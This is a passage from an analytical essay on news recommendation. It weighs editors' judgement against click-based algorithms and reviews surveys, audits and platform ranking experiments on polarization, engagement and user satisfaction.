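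The other six models matched only two or three. One of the two best was a small model from the French company Mistral, whose large model matched two. With so few articles, luck may explain much of the difference between models, so a publisher that picked the best of the eight would probably find it less accurate on new articles.

Much stronger models have appeared since these tests and may well follow an editor's instructions better, but they can't remove disagreement among the editors. In the study by Hagar and colleagues, agreement between the human raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mel and Noir report much higher figures, from 0.75 to 0.94, but these are reliabilities for a whole panel's average rating. If the average of 20 editors has a reliability of 0.75, a single editor's rating has a reliability of only about 0.13.

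A model trained or instructed to match such an average could therefore be more consistent than any one editor, but it would also hide the editors' disagreement. In the European study, one editor's scores for diversity averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2. They may have meant different things by the word, and a newsroom might learn more from discussing the difference than from averaging the scores.

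The models also wrote a reason before giving each score, which lets journalists challenge a rating they think is wrong. RADio's distances come without reasons.

### Is a measured news value just another proxy?

Bauer and colleagues point out that evaluation metrics are proxies for the concepts they are meant to capture. Goodhart's law therefore applies to a diversity score or a model's rating, as it does to clicks. A recommender rewarded for including people without Wikipedia pages could promote crime reports that name unknown suspects. If a broadcaster ranked articles by a model's rating of how forward-looking they are, its reporters could add a hopeful last paragraph to every story.

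One reply is that several disputed measures that people regularly review fail less badly than a single measure, partly because some of their errors cancel out when averaged. In the earlier example of value and pull, a story 2 points above average in clicks was worth only 1 point more than average. If we instead average four measures, each with an independent error that varies as much as pull did, a story 2 points above average on the combined score is worth 1.6 points more than average.

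The advantage shrinks if the measures share faults. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the expected value is only 1.2 points, and even an unlimited number of such measures couldn't raise it above 1.33. Shared faults are likely in practice. RADio's test used the same language software to find both political figures and minority voices, so an error in identifying the names in an article could distort both scores. Four ratings from the same language model may also share that model's biases.

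An average is also as open to manipulation as Metro's golden metric. A publisher could instead set a minimum for each measure, so that a lot of fresh news can't make up for a lack of credible news. But a recommender with many minimums has less freedom to suit individual readers. The minimums must also be defined carefully, as the problem with Alternative Voices shows.

Human reviewers, unlike extra measures, can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. An editor looking at a page full of crime suspects would see at once that the score for minority voices had gone wrong. The BBC's process relies on this kind of judgement, but its closest checks come before launch, and the reviews would need to continue for as long as the recommender was optimizing the measure.

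None of these trials tested the reply directly. A publisher could do so by optimizing recommendations for one group of readers on a single measure and for another group on several, with monthly reviews by editors. After six months, it could ask both groups whether the news they had seen was worth their time, which neither recommender had been optimized for. Until someone runs such a trial, these measures seem safer as warnings to editors than as targets for a recommender. If the balance of viewpoints suddenly falls, an editor has good reason to look at the page, even if the score is too crude for software to maximize.

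A measure that warns of a problem is useful only if the person who sees the warning can change the system. At the Dutch platform that van Es and Nguyen studied, business goals tended to take priority because of practical constraints, which five more numbers on a dashboard would not have removed. The editors who review a recommender would need the authority to change its weights even when that reduces clicks.

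## Are editors a good guide to what serves readers?

Letting editors overrule a recommender helps readers only if the editors have good judgement. Most trials of news recommenders either compared editors with software by counting clicks or treated the editors' opinions as correct. Neither method can show whether editors are a good standard.

### The case against editors

Editors favoured conflict and bad news long before they could track clicks. Galtung and Ruge included bad outcomes in their 1965 list of what makes an event newsworthy. In the early 2000s W. Lance Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Washington, complained of dramatic coverage of problems that are "often inconsequential or simply nonexistent". A recommender that copied such editors perfectly would raise the same false alarms, even if it ignored clicks.

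Editors also serve some people worse than others. The Reuters Institute surveys news audiences in dozens of countries every year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* notes that people under 35 were much more likely than older people to find the news too hard to follow, and more likely to say it didn't feel relevant to their lives.

Editors may also agree because they copy one another. For a book on imitation among newsrooms, the communication scholar Pablo Boczkowski compared the top ten stories on Argentina's three leading news sites. He reports in *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers*, a column for Communications of the ACM, that the sites shared 52 percent of the events in those stories. Readers' favourites overlapped by only 36 percent, so demand doesn't explain why the homepages were so alike. Good editors working separately would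 also agree on the biggest events, but if they watch each other's pages, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Editors also work for owners, who may influence what they publish. For its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute asked people in 26 countries and territories who influences the news. Politicians and officials ranked first overall, but Americans and Australians put media owners first. These answers show what people suspect rather than what owners do, though The Washington Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, did block the paper's presidential endorsement in 2024.

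Audience data can expose some of these failings. Axios' *A nation of news consumption hypocrites* measured demand for a topic by dividing its total views by the number of articles about it. Suppose a site publishes 200 stories on national politics in a month and gets 600,000 views, and publishes ten on rented housing and gets 80,000. Politics gets more views in total, but housing gets 8,000 per story compared with 3,000 for politics. The editors have probably neglected housing. Further housing stories may do worse than the first ten, but the editors can check by commissioning a few more.

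### The news gap

Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein made the best-known comparison of what editors promote with what readers choose. For *The news gap* (2013), they analysed more than 50,000 stories from 20 leading news sites in seven countries.

In his column, Boczkowski describes the method, which he developed with several colleagues in earlier studies. On each day of data collection, researchers treated the first ten stories on a site's homepage, reading from left to right and top to bottom, as the journalists' choices, and the site's ten most-viewed stories as the readers' choices. They then calculated the share of each list that was about public affairs, meaning politics, business, economics and international news. The rest was mostly sport, crime, entertainment and weather. If seven of the journalists' stories and five of the readers' were about public affairs, the gap was 20 percentage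 points.

Journalists chose more public affairs stories than readers did on every site. The gap at four American sites ranged from 13 percentage points at Yahoo News and the Seattle Post-Intelligencer to 17 at the Chicago Tribune. It averaged 19 points at 11 newspaper sites in Western Europe and Latin America, from 9 at Argentina's Clarín to 30 at The Guardian. The gap hardly differed between those two regions, or between conservative papers and the others. A 19-point gap amounts to about two stories in a list of ten, so the difference was consistent but moderate.

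Boczkowski worried that editors and readers might be influencing each other, so for the American sites he and Limor Peer removed every story that appeared on both lists. The gap grew by an average of 19 points. He took this as a sign that editors' and readers' independent preferences differed even more, but the increase is largely arithmetic. Suppose five of the ten stories in the example above are on both lists, and three of those five are about public affairs. Removing them leaves the journalists with four public affairs stories out of five and the readers with two out of five. The lists still differ by two stories, but the gap doubles from 20 points to 40 because each list is half as long, and this would happen whatever the shared stories were about.

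The gap narrowed during the 2008 American presidential election and a political crisis in Argentina the same year, according to Ottovordemgentschenfelde's (2014) review of the book. Readers' choices changed more than journalists' did. The Pew Research Center found something similar in 2010, when the American public and the media were "largely on the same page" at the peaks of stories such as the Haiti earthquake and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. In his earlier column, Boczkowski had seen no reason to expect readers' preferences to change.

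### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

A small gap between the homepage and the most-viewed list doesn't prove that editors have good judgement. They could close the gap completely by copying the list, and the homepage would be no better for readers. A large gap doesn't prove that either side is wrong, because editors choose a front page for everybody, while the most-viewed list adds up decisions that people made for themselves.

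Most-viewed lists also exaggerate the popularity of subjects with one big story. Suppose 1,000 readers each open one of a site's ten political stories, spread evenly, and 300 of them also open its only football report. The football report tops the list with 300 views and each political story has 100, although politics received 1,000 of the 1,300 views. In *What Do News Readers Really Want to Read About?*, a report for the Reuters Institute, Schroder (2019) argues that studies of the most popular stories neglect smaller ones that still attract many people.

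People's habits may not reflect their considered preferences either. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users for *Frictions in News Consumption* (2026). When the researchers prompted people to reconsider the news pages they followed and made it easy to change them, many changed their selections a lot, even without new information about the outlets. A recommender trained on the old selections would have learned from inertia as if it were preference.

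The reviewer of *The News Gap* objects that Boczkowski and Mitchelstein assume journalists' professional values outweigh market pressures, and so may underestimate how much falling revenue and competition affect what journalists offer. The journalists' list therefore reflects commercial pressure as well as what they think the public should know.

### What people say about editors and algorithms

If neither list is decisive, researchers can ask people how they would prefer their news to be chosen. In *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I*, Thurman, Moeller and colleagues (2019) analysed a 2016 survey of 53,314 news users in 26 countries. Respondents rated three ways of getting news: selection by editors and journalists, automatic selection based on their own past reading, and automatic selection based on their friends' reading.

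People rated selection based on their own reading slightly above selection by editors, and selection based on friends' reading lowest. Selection based on their own reading came first in 19 countries, and selection by editors came first in six, including Germany, France and Brazil. Thurman and colleagues had expected editors to do better, because in an earlier experiment people said they would rely more on experts than on algorithms.

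Distrust of the media explains some of this. People who doubted the media's political independence thought less of selection by editors than other people did, but about as well of selection based on their own reading. They seem to have regarded software as free from the influence of politicians and owners. Thurman and colleagues doubt that it is, noting that Facebook restricted access to 6,944 pieces of content in 21 countries at governments' request in the second half of 2016.

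The Reuters Institute asked the same questions again for *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023). This time, 30 percent agreed that selection based on their own past reading was a good way to get news, 27 percent said the same of selection by editors, and 19 percent said so of selection based on what their friends read. These figures mean that at least 43 percent approved of neither editors nor selection by past reading. The true figure must be higher, because people who approved of one tended to approve of the other. The Reuters Institute calls this "generalised scepticism", and it gives both editors and platforms little reason to claim a public mandate.

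People also see a risk in getting only what they like. In the 2023 survey, 48 percent worried that more personalised news might make them miss important information, and 46 percent worried that they might miss challenging viewpoints. *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), also from the Reuters Institute, found that close to half of respondents were comfortable with automatic selection of news, a smaller share than for weather, music or television. One American considered algorithms "less biased than human editors", while a 76-year-old British woman preferred "a general overview" to news in areas someone had picked for her.

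In *When We Think "News Will Find Me"* (2026), Liao, Sun and colleagues studied people who expect important news to reach them even if they don't look for it. Those who expected this most strongly considered friends and algorithms to be as authoritative as editors. The experiment had about 250 participants, according to the University of Florida (2026).

All these surveys measure readers' confidence, not how much they benefit. A patient may prefer a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold, even though antibiotics don't treat colds. The wording probably also made the algorithm more appealing, since "what I have consumed in the past" sounds like the reader's own choice, whereas editors are strangers.

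### People who avoid the news

Some people reject the editors' whole selection. In 2026, 42 percent of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. The figure was 60 percent or more in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. The share who said they were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent.

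People's reasons for avoiding the news suggest more than boredom. Singh (2026) reports in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* that, among those who avoided the news in the 2025 survey, 39 percent cited its effect on their mood, 31 percent the amount of it, 30 percent too much coverage of war and conflict, and 29 percent too much politics. Younger people were more likely to feel powerless about problems such as climate change. Press Gazette reported that 39 percent of people in the 2024 survey felt worn out by the amount of news (43 percent of women and 34 percent of men), up from 28 percent in 2019.

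Editors are only partly responsible for readers' fatigue. They did not cause the wars they report, and they no longer choose all the news that people see. In 2026 more people got news from social media and video networks (54 percent) than from news organisations' own sites and apps (51 percent), and constant phone alerts may have added to the fatigue. But readers' complaints about too much war and politics are about the subjects that editors promote most, which is a reason not to treat the editors' mix of stories as ideal.

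Clicks are a poor way to discover this problem. If 400 of a site's 1,000 regular readers stay away for a week because the news is grim, the dashboard records only the choices of the 600 who kept reading. If many of them click on stories about the war, the editor may well conclude that readers want more of it. The newsroom would have to contact the other 400 to find out what they think.

### Editors and an algorithm at Apple News

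Apple News offered a rare chance to see what editors add. In 2019, its editors picked five Top Stories from 100 to 200 suggestions a day, while an algorithm filled a separate Trending Stories list of up to six. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recorded both lists for 62 days.

They first checked whether everyone saw the same Trending Stories. They compared 83 users' screenshots with the list on a simulated iPhone, and set another simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals. They found no real sign of personalisation or local versions, so they could use a single simulated phone to see what the whole country was seeing.

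| | Editors' Top Stories | Algorithm's Trending Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Stories recorded | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different outlets | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most-used outlet | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the top three outlets | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the top ten outlets | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The editors spread attention more widely than the algorithm. They used regional papers such as The Miami Herald and The San Diego Union-Tribune when a story called for it, whereas the algorithm featured no regional outlets. The subjects differed too. Phrases typical of the algorithm's headlines included "Justin Bieber", "Kate Middleton" and "Florida man", while the editors' included "Affordable Care Act" and "Brexit deal". Bandy and Diakopoulos counted phrases instead of classifying every story, and the counts were small, so this is a rough guide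 to how the subjects differed.

Even so, Apple's editors took more than half of their stories from ten outlets. In Britain, six publishers supplied 75 percent of 1,031 top stories in an earlier study that Bandy and Diakopoulos cite. Apple's commercial interests also limited the choice, since editors featured only stories that publishers had prepared in the company's own format. This excluded small newspapers without the staff to do that, however good their reporting.

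The audit compared Apple's editors with only one algorithm, which followed what was trending. Another algorithm could have limited how often each outlet appeared. Apple also keeps its reading data private, so the audit couldn't measure whether people read the editors' choices or gained anything from them.

### What editors can do that a click count can't

Defenders of editors can argue that, even if editors sometimes choose badly, they can explain their choices in terms of what a story means to people. A recommender can output a post's score, but this only shows how the post was ranked, not why it deserved attention. In practice, editors often don't explain their choices this way, as Mr. Gates's blunter notes show.

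Readers can also hold a named editor responsible. In the 2025 survey, people wanted publications to correct mistakes more prominently, disclose their sources more fully and be open about conflicts of interest. Newspapers have procedures for correcting a wrong fact, but they seldom apologise in print for ignoring a subject. The journalists Gans studied also resisted audience research for years. Software is easier to correct, because an engineer who finds a fault in a ranking formula can fix it on every page at once.

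The most persuasive defence of editors is that they can consider needs readers don't yet know they have. In spring 2019, "measles cases" appeared nine times in the headlines Apple's editors chose and never in those its algorithm chose. A parent who had never read about measles would have had no history of clicks to signal an interest, but could still have needed the warning. Similarly, the editors in the German homepage experiment did relatively well on days of surprising news. But editors can misjudge what readers need, and a story's importance to some readers doesn't justify every dull story an editor calls important.

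### Error and paternalism

Critics often accuse editors of both error, meaning that they misjudge what would serve readers, and paternalism, meaning that they override readers' choices for the readers' own good.

If an editor wrongly assumes that young people don't care about housing policy, surveys or view counts could correct the error. An editor who knows that readers want gossip and hides it for their own good may be right about what is good for them and still be paternalistic. Better data wouldn't fix the paternalism, but giving readers more control over what they see would.

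Putting a serious story at the top of a page is mild paternalism at most, because readers can scroll past it. They had less choice when they had to buy a whole newspaper to get the football results. Helping people do what they would want on reflection may not be paternalistic either. For example, someone who worries about missing important news may be glad of an editor who sometimes puts it above the football.

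Readers complain mostly about error. In 2025 they asked for impartiality, accuracy, transparency and better reporting, and some wanted journalists to stop chasing clicks. In 2026, 45 percent preferred news that doesn't take sides, more than twice the share who preferred news that agreed with them. Editors largely set themselves the same standards. People may have given the answer they thought respectable, and they disagree about what impartiality requires. In Britain, both left and right were dissatisfied with coverage of immigration.

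### When the reader's interest and the public interest conflict

An editor may promote a story about a trade treaty so that voters can judge the government. The editor is asking one person to spend time for the benefit of others, which isn't paternalism because the purpose is not the reader's own good. Suppose that reading the story takes ten minutes and leads to a slightly better decision, worth one penny to each of a million people. Society gains £10,000, but the reader gains only a penny for ten minutes of reading.

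An editor concerned only with reader welfare would let most people skip the treaty. Many of those who avoid war coverage to protect their mood may also be doing what is best for them, since they can do little about the war. But if everyone did this, governments could conduct wars with nobody watching. Editors' judgement is therefore a more natural guide to the public interest, which they at least try to serve, than to reader welfare.

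Scholars also disagree about how much news the public interest requires. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, argues that critics of the news hold it to an ideal of citizenship that is neither realistic nor necessary for democracy. He compares good news coverage to a burglar alarm, which people can ignore until something needs their attention. By that standard, a news gap in quiet times is not a serious failure, and it is encouraging that readers turned to political news during an election and a crisis.

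Bennett replied that Zaller's standard does not allow for false alarms. This objection matters because editors like conflict, and if alarming headlines attract clicks, then clicks are no better a test. In Norway, the share of people avoiding the news rose by nine percentage points in 2026. The Reuters Institute suggests two likely reasons: a crisis over the future of Greenland and very extensive coverage of two scandals involving the crown princess. Someone who stopped following the news because of the scandals could also have missed news of the Greenland crisis.

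## Which editorial practices could work on social media and other large platforms?

A newspaper's software ranks at most a few hundred stories, which journalists have already vetted under a stated mission, whereas a platform ranks posts by strangers. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a simple model first picks about 1,000 videos for each user. The system then scores the top 200, puts them in order and applies safety checks. A large newsroom would have about 200 items on a normal day, but Meta's staff have probably watched few of the 200 videos the system scores for a user.

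People also choose a newspaper partly for its editors. A platform's users have never agreed on an editor, and some would reject the one others chose. A newsroom can tell its reporters to stop chasing clicks, but a platform's contributors will post whatever the ranking rewards. In 2019 Facebook found that foreigners, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

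That example comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents. Much of what outsiders know about platforms' own tests comes from such sources.

The table lists seven newsroom practices with their closest platform counterparts.

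| Newsroom practice | Platform counterpart | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the pool | Quality scores that limit what the system recommends | Legitimate posts get buried |
| Reserving slots | A share of the feed for vetted news | Users dislike it or learn nothing |
| Exposure minimums | A set number of displays for new posts | Spammers collect free displays |
| Scoring importance | A score for something other than engagement | People dispute the value chosen |
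| Overruling the ranking | Staff who can promote or remove a topic | Users suspect political bias |
| Asking readers | Survey questions about single posts | The company picks questions that predict return visits |
| Keeping clicks out of staff rewards | Long-term goals for engineering teams | Managers go back to numbers that move faster |

### Vetting what the system may promote

A platform can't read every post before publication, but it can publish a post without recommending it. Most large platforms already score posts for problems such as spam or clickbait and use the scores in ranking, which usually reduces engagement somewhat at first.

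The loss of engagement may be temporary. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the biggest effect came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

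Vetting therefore seems the easiest practice to transfer, at least for faults that few people would defend. But platforms have applied it loosely. In 2021 and 2022, 60 to 80 percent of the posts on Facebook's own lists of its most viewed content failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the material was copied.

A faulty classifier can do more damage than an editor who misjudges one story, because it buries every post similar to the one it gets wrong. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, note that posts repeating racist abuse to condemn it have been treated as hate speech. A platform could instead vet accounts by their record, which would catch the pages run from Kosovo but also hold back a newcomer who happened to film something important.

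### Reserving slots for news

The best test of reserved slots is part of a field experiment that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 election, participants saw either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative, which 1,444 people received, added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources on subjects that matched each user's interests. News made up as much as 15 percent of that feed.

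The added news reduced affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the other party relative to one's own, by 0.044 standard deviations. It was mainly meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not measurably do so. People also rated their experience on the platforms slightly lower, by 0.068 standard deviations. On a bell curve, these changes would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th for polarization and the 47th for experience.

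Stray and colleagues don't know why people's experiences got worse. Negative news may have upset people, or the added posts may have replaced political posts they valued. The setting may also matter, because people read a newspaper for news but may open Facebook to see a cousin's wedding photos. The extra headlines may have added little to people's knowledge because the election was already hard to miss that autumn.

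The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A platform that reserved slots everywhere might see larger effects, including a larger fall in satisfaction.

### Guaranteeing exposure

Guaranteeing every post a minimum number of displays is hard on a large platform. Suppose 500 million people each see 150 posts a day, for a total of 75 billion displays, and users publish 100 million new posts a day. Guaranteeing each new post 1,000 displays would take 100 billion displays, more than the platform has. Guaranteeing 100 would take only about 13 percent of the total, but a spammer with 1,000 accounts that each posted 50 times a day would get five million guaranteed displays a day.

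A platform could give the guarantee to vetted accounts rather than to individual posts. Spotify has discussed a similar idea, in which a playlist counts as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. This gives lesser-known musicians some attention without guaranteeing any to each song.

Of the seven practices, guarantees have the weakest platform evidence. A chronological feed is a crude guarantee, because every account a user follows gets a turn. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated one on X. Users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts on average, but spread their retweets more evenly among the accounts they already followed. Engagement rose in about a third of the months studied. These results come from a model that let users see only accounts they had retweeted before, so they can't show whether a guarantee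 would help unknown accounts find an audience.

### Scoring something other than popularity

Aftenposten's journalists give each story a news value, which the software combines with clicks. Platform researchers have tried something similar with scores for hostility and constructiveness.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. They observed 1,256 Americans for three days in the summer of 2024, then changed the feeds of some participants for a week.

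In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down participants' feeds. Afterwards, these participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group. In a second experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. While scrolling, participants reported less anger and sadness in the first experiment and more in the second, by about four or five points, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions.

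Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, but that doesn't rule out an effect large enough to worry a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. A larger experiment might have confirmed this drop of more than a third or shown it to be chance.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is more informative about engagement because it was larger and longer. One of its feeds promoted posts that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Polarization fell by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that did only the promoting had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

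Across all five feeds, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximizing the time these users spent, so a company may sometimes be able to improve a feed at no commercial cost. The effect on polarization is less certain. It appeared in the main surveys, but *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the results, reports that questions placed in the feed itself did not detect it.

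None of these scores measures importance as an editor would understand it. A friendly post about gardening might do well on all of them, while an angry eyewitness account of police violence might do badly. A platform that relied on them alone could produce a calmer feed that omitted the day's main news.

Platforms could also let each user choose the score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model identified which values each post expressed, and users decided how much weight to give each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants tried to distinguish the feed based on their values from X's normal feed.

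People could recognise their reordered feed, but less reliably as they adjusted more values. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. The average correlation was 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), so any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds only about 53 percent of the time. Recognising a feed doesn't show that a person benefits from it, because someone could correctly identify the "caring" feed, approve of it and still find it too dull to open again.

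### A well-meant score that went wrong

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passive scrolling. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call this measure an explicit proxy for well-being. In practice the ranking gave extra weight to actions such as comments and reshares.

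People also comment when they are furious. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal, citing leaked documents, reported that publishers and European political parties had complained to Facebook that the change rewarded outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative.

Facebook's tests on users found few problems with the new ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, 0.5 percent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

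Such a test can't detect what the parties described. If a party writes angrier posts because most users have the new ranking, people in the comparison group see those posts too. Both groups get a worse feed, and the difference between them stays small. An editor would be more likely to notice the change, since editors read what their reporters write. A platform that introduces a new score needs a similar check, such as tracking how posts from a fixed sample of publishers change over the following year.

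In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. The company had effectively made an editorial decision that these predictions were unsuitable for politics, though acceptable for content such as holiday photos.

### Who may overrule the ranking?

Facebook had already tried employing something like editors. Software found popular subjects for its Trending Topics list, and contractors, many of them young journalists, wrote the descriptions and could add or remove topics. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported a former contractor's claim that colleagues had kept stories of interest to conservatives off the list. A Republican senator demanded an explanation. Facebook said its own investigation had found no evidence of systematic bias.

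In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contractors who edited its Trending list and left the selection largely to software. Within days the list promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook closed the feature in 2018.

Facebook's contractors did much the same work as Apple's news editors, but Apple advertises that it has editors, while Facebook presented its list as a guide to what was popular. Users who learned that people were choosing the items had reason to feel misled, whether or not the choices were biased. Naming the editors and publishing their reasons would have helped with that complaint, but conservatives and liberals would still have disagreed about who should hold the job.

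Removing human editors doesn't make a feed neutral either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news outlets. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but their party identification didn't shift. These effects could have occurred without anyone at X intending them.

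X's Community Notes let users correct posts without an appointed editor. Users write the notes, and the system favours those rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes were rated as more helpful and did more to correct false information. But agreement takes time, and people may never reach it on the most divisive subjects. An editor can put a flood warning at the top of a page within a minute. Platforms could probably give named staff that power more safely for emergencies, where few people would object, than for ordinary politics.

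### Asking users what was worthwhile

Asking users what they want to see avoids the need for a common editor, and their answers sometimes contradict the ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the algorithm's top ten posts and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see posts like each one.

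Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The posts it chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other party.

Milli and colleagues then worked out what a third feed would contain if it showed each person the ten posts they had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking readers what they want may therefore improve their welfare but make them less likely to hear from opponents, which is arguably bad for the public interest.

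When several posts had the same rating, the researchers chose the less hostile ones. This small change greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with posts from the user's own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. They question a small sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers. At that level, posts with predicted ratings one standard deviation above average would get real ratings only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Such a model predicts ratings of individual posts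 poorly but can still slightly improve billions of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

How much user surveys help depends a lot on the question. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Users seem to have got videos that suited them better, but even a video that matches someone's interests perfectly can keep them up too late, and answers to this question wouldn't show that.

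In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at the company, wanted a question that would predict whether people come back the next day. They asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted return visits better than answers to "Was this video worth your time?"

Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63. For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it was only about 0.51, so people often expected to come back for things they didn't rate as especially worthwhile. If a company chooses its survey question because it predicts return visits, the survey becomes another proxy for engagement. An outside body could reduce this risk by choosing the question and publishing the results.

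### Goals for the people who build the feed

Like Gawker's writers, platform engineers have targets. Cunningham and colleagues explain that companies commonly decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week test, and judge each team over six to twelve months by comparing users who received the team's changes with users who did not.

Short tests can lead platforms to reward engineers for the wrong work. Removing Facebook's penalty for clickbait would have looked like a success after a month, while demoting tabloid videos on YouTube would have looked like a failure after three weeks. Longer tests reversed both results, though at Facebook this may have taken as long as two years. Waiting for longer tests doesn't require agreement about politics or values, so it may be one of the simpler practices to adopt.

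Longer tests would still measure activity, and satisfaction would be a better goal. But satisfaction barely responds to most ranking changes, and Facebook's staff found measures of it too noisy for everyday decisions. A team that can't show progress for a year is in a weak position when managers set budgets. Gawker's small, vague bonus for good conversation had also lost out to traffic.

Even if platforms did not reward engineers for engagement, creators who earn money from views would still have the same incentive as the Kenyan writers paid by the click.

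### Who chooses the values?

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues argue that platforms' usual way of fixing recommenders is too reactive. A company notices a problem such as clickbait, trains a classifier to detect it and adjusts the ranking. A fix can also create a new problem. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks can reduce clickbait but encourage compulsive use. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and to solve those problems according to their own moral views.

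The paper, whose five authors include Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, borrows from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. It recommends four lines of work:

- agreed measures of how people are doing, such as those governments use for well-being;
- a role in design and operation for users and others affected;
- systems that learn what people value by interacting with them, instead of inferring it from passive scrolling;
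- more weight for judgements that people make after reflection.

Drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food charity helped design the system that decides who should deliver what to whom. Each helped build a model of their own preferences. The system then made each decision by a vote, in which every model ranked the options and higher ranks earned more points. Participants considered the system fair, and it distributed food better than before. But they all wanted to deliver food, whereas a platform's users have no such common purpose. A vote among users would decide whose preferences win, but it wouldn't make the losers accept the feed.

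Reflection may be easier to add. A platform could show people a summary of what they watched last month and ask how well it matched their goals. The total might dismay someone who enjoyed each video, and a survey after each video would miss that reaction.

In their 2022 survey of the field, Stray and colleagues add that a company can't avoid this question just by removing harmful content. A ban on false news doesn't determine which true story should come first. They also describe a case where the user's wishes are a poor guide. If a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder, should it refuse to recommend the diet videos they ask for? Newspaper editors seldom face this choice because they don't know who is reading.

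### Would user control, competition or regulation do more?

Critics of editorial methods could reply that users should control their own feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) presents a scenario in which people describe in words the feeds they want, with separate ones for news, friends and entertainment. This would remove the dispute over a common editor, and language models make it practical.

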